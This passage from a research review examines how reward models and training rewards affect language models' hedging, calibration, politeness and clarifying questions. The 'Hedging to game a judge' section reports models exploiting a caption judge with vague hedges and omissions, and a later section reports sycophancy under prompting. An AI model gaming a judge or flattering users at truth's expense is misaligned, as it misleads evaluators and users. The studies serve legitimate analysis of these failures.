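Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the version with preference training did the opposite. LLaMA-2 models showed the same reversal, which suggests that preference training caused it.

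In a separate experiment, readers used the hedges that raters disliked to decide whether to check an answer. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of replies to hard questions about capitals and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on replies that said "I'm certain". When the reply was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. A model that drops its hedges therefore sounds certain to readers, even if it never says that it is.

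False confidence also had lasting effects. In a 50-round game, other participants saw an AI agent's full answers and learned after each round whether they had been right to rely on it. In one version, five of the first 20 answers were confident but wrong. Participants made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds and 86% afterwards, when the wording was reliable again. In another, the agent needlessly hedged five correct answers. Participants did worse at first (66%) but recovered to 98%.

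### The same penalty in newer reward models

The OpenAssistant model is old and fairly weak, so its scores may not have been typical. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on it and four newer reward models, including the one that led a standard ranking. They used about 27,000 questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They phrased each answer either as "The answer is ..." or as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...".

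They first measured how often a reward model scored a right answer above a wrong one when both were stated plainly. They then hedged the right answer, measured again, and took the drop in that rate as the penalty for hedging.

| Reward model | Penalty for hedging a right answer | Penalty after correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (tested by Zhou and colleagues) | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Skywork, built on Qwen (0.6 billion parameters) | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
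| Skywork, built on Qwen (8 billion) | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Skywork, built on Llama (8 billion) | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Allen Institute for AI, built on Llama (8 billion) | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |

The newer models had larger penalties, partly because the old one had less accuracy to lose. In another of Fein and colleagues' tests, the old model picked the right solution to school mathematics problems about half the time, no better than chance.

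The newer penalties are still severe. On mathematics questions, the Llama-based Skywork model scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time, so hedging usually affected the score more than correctness did. The model scored a hedged wrong answer above the plain version in only 0.7% of cases.

The penalty hardly depended on whether doubt was appropriate. Even on questions where the Llama-based Skywork model ranked a wrong answer above the right one, it scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version between 87% and 100% of the time, depending on the benchmark. This makes the penalty hard to defend as a way of marking down needless doubt in answers the model recognizes as right.

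For the correction in the last column, Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activity over hedged answers, subtracted the average over plain ones, and removed the resulting direction from the model's calculations. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%, so developers could easily remove most of the bias without lowering that average. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected scores, so we don't yet know whether such a model would hedge when it should.

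Dropping the reward model is unlikely to remove the bias towards high certainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of how models express doubt, cites a study that found this bias both in a reward model and in a language model trained with DPO, which uses no separate reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarizes evidence that the bias comes from the raters, who are also less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. A rater who can't check an answer may take a confident tone as a sign that it is right.

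DeVilling goes too far in arguing that preference training gives a model no incentive to be truthful. The four newer reward models picked the right solution to school mathematics problems between 75% and 85% of the time, so they do reward truth. However, a few words of doubt can lower an answer's reward by more than being right raises it.

### Raters or pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so the reward model's biases can come from that model as well as from raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models keep some of the original model's leanings.

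Researchers gave ten reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in the vocabulary as a reply. Models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom". The underlying language models showed the same difference in their token probabilities before any assistant training.

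Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both families on identical preference data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. About 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not between either of them and Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

They didn't test hedges. Pretraining is probably not the main source of the hedge penalty. Zhou and colleagues' pretrained models hedged more than they expressed certainty, so a reward model that inherited this tendency should favor hedging. Fein and colleagues' results also allow a rough comparison. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models share a training method but have different base models, and their penalties are 27.1 and 23.1 points. The two Llama-based models come from different developers, and their penalties are 27.1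 and 22.6 points. The base model may affect the size of the penalty, but the penalty appears with both base model families.

The inherited preference for relationship words could matter more for courtesy. A reward model built on Gemma might give warm replies slightly higher scores than one built on Llama would, even if both learned from the same raters. No one has tested this on complete replies.

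### Why a right-or-wrong reward never favours silence

A correctness reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", regardless of what a rater would prefer. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing still has the higher expected reward when the chance is only 1%.

The KL formula shows how strong this pressure is. Suppose the reference model abstains in half of its attempts at a question, and 30% of its answers are right. With β at 0.05, ideal training multiplies the probability of each right answer by about 485 million relative to every other response. Abstentions fall to fewer than one in 100 million. Wrong answers to that question nearly disappear too, so learning to guess does harm only on new questions, where the model may not know the right answer but has learned to always give an answer.

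A correctness reward gives "I think it's 42" and "It's 42" the same score, but it should still make honest verbal hedges rarer. Suppose a model hedges in half of its attempts at a question, and 30% of the hedged attempts are right, compared with 60% of the plain ones. Hedged attempts then make up only a third of the right answers, so ideal training reduces hedging on that question from 50% to 33%. The more informative the hedges are about accuracy, the more of them the reward removes, while hedges unrelated to accuracy would stay at their original rate.

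In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted how many factual questions models left unanswered and measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers calculate this error by grouping answers by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct.

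| Model | Questions left unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, assistant version | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| After SFT on reasoning examples | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-V3, assistant version | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning version | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The Qwen and DeepSeek models answered different sets of questions, so their counts can be compared only within each family. "Shared questions" are those that all the models being compared attempted.

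DeepSeek's results look like the predicted effect of a correctness reward, although R1 also became more accurate and better calibrated. But the Qwen models had already almost stopped abstaining after supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning changed almost nothing. A 32-billion-parameter version followed the same pattern, leaving 2,492 questions unanswered before fine-tuning, 76 after it, and 63 after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning examples came from R1, so these models may have copied a readiness to answer that R1 had acquired from rewards. The counts also include replies from which the researchers could not extract an answer, so they don't measure only admitted ignorance.

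### Charging for wrong answers

The simplest way to make abstaining worthwhile is to charge for mistakes. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a version by Kalai and colleagues in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). With a probability p of being right, the average reward for answering is

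$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so the model does better to say that it doesn't know.

According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), TruthRL sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, which makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty size. Both methods teach the model to decide whether to answer, but give it no incentive to distinguish an answer that is 55% likely to be right from one that is 95% likely.

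### Rewarding an honest number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z-(q-z)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way of marking weather forecasts. To see what it encourages, suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². The average is

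$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right]-(1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq-q^2 \;=\; p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last form shows that the model does best by stating its true chance, q = p, which earns p² on average. At a 30% chance, stating 0.3 earns 0.09, while stating 1 earns 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

Since p² grows with p, the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic score would remove this guarantee. The model would then earn about −0.31 on average for reporting 30% confidence in an answer with a 30% chance of being right, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

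Under this reward, the model keeps guessing instead of returning to "I don't know", but it states its confidence in each guess. An honest guess at 30% confidence earns 0.09, while a worthless answer at zero confidence earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. One set of training questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples so that uncertainty would often be justified.

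| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the new reward, calibration error on HotpotQA fell almost to zero, while accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points. The improvement in calibration partly carried over to other kinds of question.

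The correctness-only row suggests that this model stated nearly full confidence in every answer. A model that always states 100% confidence has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. That share was 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other tests, which matches the measured calibration errors. On HotpotQA, the model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues asked the model for a confidence number only during testing, never during training, so this overconfidence was a by-product of rewarding correct answers.

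### Internal and stated confidence in Qwen3-8B

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked confidence while training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and a plain correctness reward. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so confidence became almost equal across everything the model wrote.

These figures appear to describe the model's internal confidence, because the accompanying overconfidence scores match the paper's results for token probabilities. Ma and colleagues also asked the model to state its confidence as a number, and the two measures changed differently. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Discrimination is the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

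| Measure of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Overconfidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated number, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated number, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Overall calibration error fell on both measures, largely because the model got more answers right. Overconfidence rose in the token probabilities but fell in the stated numbers. Even so, the stated numbers became less useful, because after training they barely differed between right and wrong answers.

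The sizes of these changes are doubtful because overconfidence is larger than calibration error in the first two rows. That should be impossible under the paper's formulas, which make overconfidence one part of calibration error. The claim that internal confidence rose is more reliable than any estimate of how much calibration worsened.

Korbak and colleagues showed that an optimal model may divide its probability among tied responses. Ma and colleagues' argument that overconfidence follows from the correctness reward itself therefore isn't quite right, because it assumes that any optimal model must put all its probability on a single right response. The self-reinforcing drift that Sinha and colleagues describe is a more likely reason for the collapse.

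None of these measurements covers verbal hedges in the replies. *Reward Bias Substitution* mentions evidence that reasoning models use more markers of uncertainty as they work through a problem and backtrack. A model may therefore write "wait, maybe not" many times in its reasoning and then give an answer without hedges.

### What calibration costs in accuracy

Damani and colleagues' reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point, but Ma and colleagues found a larger loss when they tried it on the 2024 problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. Accuracy there was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for plain GRPO. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, the model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward did slightly better, at 90.2% compared with 88.0%.

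The formula suggests one reason for this difference. An honest model's average reward is p², so raising its chance of being right from 0.2 to 0.3 adds only 0.05, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under a plain correctness reward, either improvement would add 0.1. The combined reward therefore gives the model less incentive to improve on hard questions and more incentive to improve on easy ones. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which may weaken this effect.

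Ma and colleagues offer another explanation. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so a training step that makes right answers more likely also raises confidence. In a model that is already overconfident, this conflicts with improving calibration, which requires lowering confidence.

Their method, DCPO, rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately and applies each reward only to its own tokens. It also partly compares the stated confidence with the success rate across the group of attempts, a steadier target than a single right or wrong result. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy on the five benchmarks, about the same as plain GRPO, and its calibration error was 0.128. Much of the conflict therefore seems to come from GRPO's use of one score for the whole response.

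In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) keep a single reward but ask the model for two confidence scores, one for its answer and one for the reasoning behind it. They start from Damani and colleagues' reward and subtract a penalty. If the answer is right, the penalty is for any gap between the two scores, and if it is wrong, the penalty is for confidence in the reasoning. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B after training on mathematics.

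| Training reward | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics calibration error | Accuracy on other questions | Calibration error on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 0.42 | 51.4% | 0.34 |
| Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

The correctness-only model improved in mathematics but became less accurate and more overconfident elsewhere. RL-ARC gave the best calibration in both settings. Its accuracy advantage is clearer on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where Damani and colleagues' reward lowered mathematics accuracy by 7.4 percentage points and RL-ARC lowered it by 2.8.

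However, RL-ARC's reward doesn't fully encourage a model to report its true chance of being right. If both extra penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 40%, because the penalties penalise high confidence. This bias towards lower numbers could be part of why the method works for models that start out overconfident.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can train a model's stated confidence only on the values the model already produces. If the model always writes 95% or 100%, it is never rewarded for writing 30% when 30% is accurate. Hua and colleagues had the same problem with low opening offers from their Craigslist buyer and solved it with supervised fine-tuning. When Damani and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a model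 before reinforcement learning on mathematics, they got the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly.

### Hedging to game a judge

A reward can also produce too much hedging, when a vague claim is harder to mark wrong than a definite one. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to write long descriptions of images, treats this as a common way to exploit a judge. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, lists the differences between the trained model's caption and a reference caption, checks each one against the image and counts the errors. For example, a caption that calls an awning "red or orange" is hard to contradict.

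The method has two defences. The judge's instructions say to treat a hedge as an error if the image clearly supports a definite claim, and to accept it if the image is really ambiguous. After the judge has finished, a separate program counts phrases such as "possibly", "seems", "might be" and "hard to tell", along with some uses of "or". It allows one hedge for every 90 words, then multiplies the reward R by a factor for the rest:

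$$R \;\leftarrow\; R\times e^{-0.1\times\text{excess hedges}}$$

Each excess hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905. A 200-word caption may contain two hedges without penalty. If it contains five, the three extra ones reduce its reward by about 26%.

A model can also play safe by saying less. When the judge instead gave each caption a single overall score, the trained model wrote much shorter captions, with fewer false claims but more missing facts. Leaving things out was the safe choice under that score, but giving no answer earns nothing under a right-or-wrong reward. Whether reward training makes a model more or less cautious depends on how much the reward penalizes mistakes and omissions. This fits the surface-style reading, in which a model expresses doubt when doing so is rewarded, whether or not the doubt is real.

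Counting hedging words is a crude remedy because it ignores the image. It penalizes five honest hedges about a blurred photograph as much as five evasive ones about a sharp photograph. The list also includes "around", so "chairs around a table" might count as a hedge. Fein and colleagues found much the same fault in reward models, which penalize words that express doubt whether or not the doubt is justified.

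Damani and colleagues' squared error avoids this fault for numbers because it penalizes doubt only when the doubt is misplaced. In principle, a developer could extend it to words by assigning each phrase a probability, such as 0.7 for "probably", and scoring the reply as if the model had stated that number. If the reply had a 30% chance of being right, "probably" would score 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7² = −0.07 on average, while a phrase that readers take to mean "about one chance in three" would score almost 0.09. The developer would first need to find out what probability readers attach to each phrase.

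## Honest and kind answers during preference training

A person who calls a cake "not amazing" may be unsure what they think of it, or may be sparing the baker's feelings. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removes that ambiguity by fixing the speaker's opinion in advance. In one of its 13 short scenes, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The prompt gives the expert's private rating, from one to five stars. The model then picks what the expert would say from eight options: "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing", or "not" followed by one of these words. If an expert who gave the cake one star says it was "not amazing", the mild wording is due to courtesy rather than uncertainty.

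Murthy and colleagues gave these scenes to small open models at successive points in preference training, and to commercial models with and without extended reasoning. They compared the answers using a mathematical model of polite speech that psychologists had built to explain people's choices.

### A mathematical model of polite speech

*Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) describes two listeners and two speakers, each more sophisticated than the last. The simplest is a literal listener, who takes words at face value. On hearing "terrible", this listener judges how likely each rating is by how well the word fits that rating.

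The first speaker knows the true rating and chooses words for their effect on the literal listener. Informational utility is the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the true rating. Social utility is the rating that the listener comes to expect, since people like to hear that their work is good. A weight φ (phi), between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At 1 the speaker wants only to inform, and at 0 only to please. For an utterance u and a true rating s, the speaker's choice follows

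$$P(u \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\alpha\big[\varphi \,\ln P_{\text{literal}}(s \mid u) + (1-\varphi)\,E_{\text{literal}}(\text{stars} \mid u)\big]\Big)$$

where α determines how reliably the speaker picks the best option.

Suppose the cake deserves one star and the speaker can say only "terrible" or "not amazing". After hearing "terrible", the literal listener gives one star a probability of 0.8 and expects 1.3 stars. "Not amazing" rules out only five stars and leaves the other four ratings equally likely, so one star has a probability of 0.25 and the listener expects 2.5 stars. With φ at 0.9, "terrible" has a utility of 0.9 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.3 = −0.07, and "not amazing" has 0.9 × ln 0.25 + 0.1 × 2.5 = −1.00. The table gives the resulting choices for α = 1 and for α = 4.8, about the average Murthy and colleagues found for OpenAI's models.

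| φ | Utility of "terrible" | Utility of "not amazing" | Says "terrible", α = 1 | Says "terrible", α = 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.07 | −1.00 | 72% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 38% | 9% |

The second listener knows that speakers may be kind, so infers both the rating and the speaker's φ. For example, the baker might already know the cake was worth one star and think the expert is equally likely to have a φ of 0.9 or 0.3. With α at 1, hearing "terrible" raises the probability that the expert is the blunter one (φ = 0.9) from 50% to 65%, while hearing "not amazing" lowers it from 50% to 31%.

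The second speaker anticipates these inferences and cares about them. This adds a presentational utility, which is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the φ that the speaker wants to project. The total is

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(\varphi)$$

with three weights that add up to 1. Yoon and colleagues also subtract a small cost for longer phrases, which Murthy and colleagues drop because their models choose from a list. Researchers fit this second speaker to the data, so a reported φ is the balance that the speaker's words project. The speaker's actual priorities are in the ω weights, and the two can differ.

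Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States, using ratings from zero to three hearts. They told participants to imagine a speaker who wanted to be informative, kind or both. When the work was bad, participants used phrases like "wasn't terrible" most often for a speaker who wanted to be both. The full model explained 97% of the variation in their choices. A version without social utility explained 96%, but a comparison that penalizes flexible models still favoured the full model by a factor of at least 50,000. The fitted φ was 0.49 for the informative goal, 0.37 for the kind one and 0.36 for both.

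### Eight training runs

Murthy and colleagues trained each of two assistant models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on two collections of preference data. UltraFeedback contains synthetic judgements that emphasize following instructions, truthfulness and honesty. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. In each run, the researchers did one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, then one pass of preference training with either DPO or PPO. They tested the models at evenly spaced checkpoints during preference training.

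| Comparison | Difference in the fitted weights |
|---|---|
| Qwen against Llama | Qwen had more informational weight, less presentational weight and generally less social weight |
| UltraFeedback against HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback gave more informational weight and HH-RLHF more social weight, most clearly under DPO |
| PPO against DPO | Similar patterns except in φ: about 0.7 in all four PPO runs, but almost 1 for Qwen and lower for Llama under DPO |

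The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. Murthy and colleagues link this to rapid changes that other researchers have seen in mathematics training. In *Echo Chamber*, for example, small models settled on one format within a single pass through the questions. The settings list a peak learning rate, so smaller updates later in the run may also have contributed.

All eight runs ended with φ leaning towards information, even on HH-RLHF, the dataset that Murthy and colleagues expected to favour social goals. Preference training therefore doesn't have to make a model project kindness by being less candid. A general bias towards plain statements, like the one that makes reward models score hedged answers lower, might also push φ towards information, but the experiment did not test for it.

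The starting model mattered more than the data or the algorithm. Training on different data changed a run's final result, but it didn't make Qwen and Llama converge. This resembles Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models keep some of the leanings of the language models they are built from. Murthy and colleagues attribute the lasting difference to the base model and its pretraining data. However, Alibaba and Meta had already trained their models as assistants before the experiment, so the difference may come from that training.

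The comparison between PPO and DPO is also hard to interpret. All four PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, whose training data included parts of both collections, so two PPO runs from the same starting model differed only in their prompts and earlier fine-tuning. The DPO runs, by contrast, trained directly on each collection's comparisons. The shared reward model could explain why φ converged under PPO, particularly with a KL coefficient of only 0.001, and why the choice of data seemed to matter less there. It can't be the whole explanation, because the ω weights for Qwen and Llama remained different under PPO.

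None of the eight runs used a task reward. Both collections contain judgements of whole responses, including their manner, so the experiment shows how preference training changes the balance between honesty and kindness. Training on right answers alone could affect that balance differently.

### Reasoning models and blunter answers

The commercial models seem at first to fill this gap, because developers train reasoning models partly on checkable answers. Murthy and colleagues compared two models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, one without extended reasoning and one that reasons before it answers, at a low and a medium setting. When the prompt set no goal, φ was 0.228 higher at the low setting than without reasoning, and 0.211 higher at the medium setting. For the first speaker in the cake example, a rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.72 would increase the use of "terrible" from about 50% to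 62% with α at 1, and from 48% to 92% with α at 4.8.

Raising reasoning from the low to the medium setting made no significant difference. The ω weights changed less consistently than φ. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models put significantly more weight on informing than their models without reasoning, but Google's showed no significant difference in any of the three weights.

Correctness rewards may have caused the rise in φ, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell. The comparison pairs Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ChatGPT-4o with o4-mini. (One passage names Claude 3.7 as the model without reasoning, but the results and the appendix name Claude 3.5.) Default manners can differ this much even between models that don't reason at length. In Zhao and Hawkins' multiple-choice test, Llama-3.3-70B's default answers most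 resembled the ones it gave when told to be both kind and informative, with a rank correlation of 0.80. GPT-4o's default answers most resembled its purely informative ones, with a rank correlation of 0.99 but an ordinary correlation of only 0.64.

Reasoning models can also go through preference training. Murthy and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-R1 had an additional round of it for safety after its training on checkable answers. That later stage could have increased or reduced any bluntness R1 had learned from mathematics.

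Reasoning itself may also change the answer, whatever the model's training. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on instruction-tuned models that had no explicit training to produce reasoning traces. Its dilemmas offer an honest and a deceptive option, and being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models either answered at once or first wrote out their deliberations, sometimes in a set number of sentences between one and 64. They favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they answered at once. Deliberation made them more honest, and longer deliberation generally had a larger effect.

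The arguments in the deliberations did not fully explain this. When Gemini 3 Flash read the deliberations with the decision removed, it correctly identified about 97% of those that ended in an honest recommendation but only 53%, about chance, of those that ended in a deceptive one. Deceptive answers were also much more likely to flip when the researchers reworded the dilemma or sampled a new answer. Yuan and colleagues suggest that honesty is the more stable default and that writing more text gives a model more chances to return to it. If the same is true of the cake scenes, reasoning variants would be blunter even if no correctness reward had shaped them. The dilemmas are only a rough parallel, because honesty costs the user money in the dilemmas but hurts somebody else's feelings in the cake scenes.

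An earlier experiment found the opposite effect. In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) had models act as tour guides helping a tourist choose between mushrooms. Some statements were true but useless, while others were false but led the tourist to a better mushroom, for example by overstating the value of spots. Prompting the models to reason first made them more helpful but often less truthful, and the evidence of a shift towards helpfulness was very strong for four of the seven models. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo remained truthful throughout. The researchers also tested two models before and after preference training, and both became more honest and more helpful.

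Reasoning may therefore strengthen whichever goal the situation makes prominent. Murthy and colleagues' results fit this idea. When they told the commercial models to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, φ dropped sharply, with the steepest change between no reasoning and a little reasoning. Under that prompt, the models' wording projected kindness, but the fitted weights on actually informing or pleasing the listener were low. Murthy and colleagues read this pattern as a sign of sycophancy, which means pleasing a user at the expense of the truth.

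Such prompts affected the models much more than the same goals affected people. Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, conclude that models can easily be manipulated into dropping one value for another. This supports the surface-style reading, because a firm disposition to be honest or kind should not change with one sentence. But a model that has been told to please someone may just be following instructions, so the result is weaker evidence of what it would do if its training had given it conflicting aims.

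A more direct test of task reward would be to train Qwen and Llama on mathematics problems, rewarding them only for correct answers, and to give them the cake scenes at each checkpoint, with and without time to reason. Since the reward would have nothing to do with cakes or feelings, any shift in φ would be a side effect of learning to answer the problems correctly.

### How far to trust the fitted weights

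The value of φ depends on how much pleasure the researchers assume each star brings, so a φ of 0.7 does not mean that a model is 70% honest. If a star counted for half as much in the worked example, a speaker with φ at 0.3 would say "terrible" 48% of the time instead of 38%. The human values come from a scale of four ratings instead of five, so the models' values are not directly comparable with them. Yoon and colleagues also gave every participant a goal, so there is no human default to compare with the models' default.

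The second speaker's choices depend on φ only through presentational utility, so the less weight a model gives that utility, the less its answers reveal about φ. Qwen had the lower presentational weight in the training runs, which makes its φ of almost 1 less certain than it looks.

The politeness model also seems to describe language models less closely than it describes people. Murthy and colleagues tested it on commercial models' answers that they had not used for fitting. The average squared error was 0.03 with the fitted weights and 0.06 with randomly chosen ones. If that is the error in the predicted probability of each phrase, a typical prediction was off by about 17 percentage points. The fitted weights explain some of the models' behaviour but leave much of it unexplained.

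Another problem is that small models may not answer reliably. In Zhao and Hawkins' test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Murthy and colleagues used as a starting point, had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with human choices, and models of this size often failed to do the multiple-choice task at all. Murthy and colleagues' method doesn't require human-like answers, because they measured what each phrase meant to each model by separately asking the model whether a speaker with a given rating thought the cake was, say, "terrible". But if a model often picks a phrase more or less at random, its answers can't show a stable balance between honesty and kindness.

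The result may also depend on these measurements of meaning. An online formalization shares the title of Yoon and colleagues' paper, *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*. It replaced their full statistical fit with a single estimate of how well each word suits each rating, and allowed φ only five values. It could no longer establish the central prediction, that a speaker who wants to be both kind and informative about the worst work prefers "not terrible" to "terrible". Murthy and colleagues also use single estimates, but smooth them.

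### Kind answers in free text

A speaker who must choose from a list of eight phrases can soften bad news only by using "not" or telling a white lie. Zhao and Hawkins collected 1,248 free replies to similar scenes, half from people and half from three large models. About 42% of the replies used a phrase of the kind on the list, but only 35 of those, fewer than 3% of all replies, softened a judgement with "not". The choice between "terrible" and "not terrible" therefore covers a very small part of how people and models are polite.

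They mostly relied on other strategies when given a free choice. When a poem deserved no hearts and the speaker wanted to be both kind and informative, one person wrote, "You are talented. Put in more effort and it will be superb." A model praised the effort and the poem's potential, then said that "the rhythm and flow could use some improvement". Models often combined a compliment with a suggestion. People used more casual words, such as "awesome", while models used more formal ones, such as "fabulous".

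Zhao and Hawkins labelled the strategies in each reply using Brown and Levinson's categories. Two language models did a first pass, which the researchers checked by hand. Both people and models used more compliments and other positive politeness as the ratings rose, but the models still overused negative politeness when the news was good. For a poem worth two hearts out of three, a person who wanted to be informative wrote that it "has merit and it's pretty good", while a model wrote that "there's definitely room for improvement in a few places". In a 2026 master's thesis on the same experiments, Haoran Zhao warns that users may not know whether such wording reflects a negative judgement or only the model's habitual politeness.

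The models' replies were also more stereotyped than people's. A simple classifier identified which of four goals a model had been given about 70% of the time, compared with about 40% for people. This agrees with Murthy and colleagues' finding that goals in the prompt affect models more than they affect people, and extends it to replies that the models wrote themselves.

Free text also weakens the conflict between honesty and kindness that the cake task depends on. Each of the eight phrases conveys little more than a rating, so any phrase that spares the baker's feelings about a one-star cake also hides the truth. In a written reply, a model can praise a poet's effort and still say that the rhythm needs work, which is kinder and more useful than "terrible". A model that learned to be more informative could therefore become blunter on the multiple-choice test while staying just as courteous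 in conversation.

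## Questions and acknowledgements, in replies and in private reasoning

A reply can be honest and kind and still answer the wrong question, because the user left something out and the reply rests on a guess. People prevent this with grounding acts, such as asking what the other person meant. Findings on how training affects these acts seem to conflict. Model replies to users contain far fewer questions than human replies do, and preference training seems to reduce the number further. But when one model was trained to get right answers, its private reasoning, the text it generates before answering, came to include more and more questions addressed to itself.

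### Fewer questions than people ask

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 human conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had a model write the next message, given the real conversation so far.

The researchers counted three acts. A clarifying question checks what the other person meant. A follow-up question assumes the meaning is understood and asks for more information. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals understanding. GPT-4 labelled the messages, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on a test sample.

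GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, asked 64% fewer follow-up questions and gave 83% fewer acknowledgements than people did. It asked 85% fewer clarifying questions in the English lessons and none in the other two collections. One student described being the leader of the class, "like the president or mayor". The human teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 replied more courteously, writing "That's great to hear!" and remarking on the responsibility, but it did not check what the student meant.

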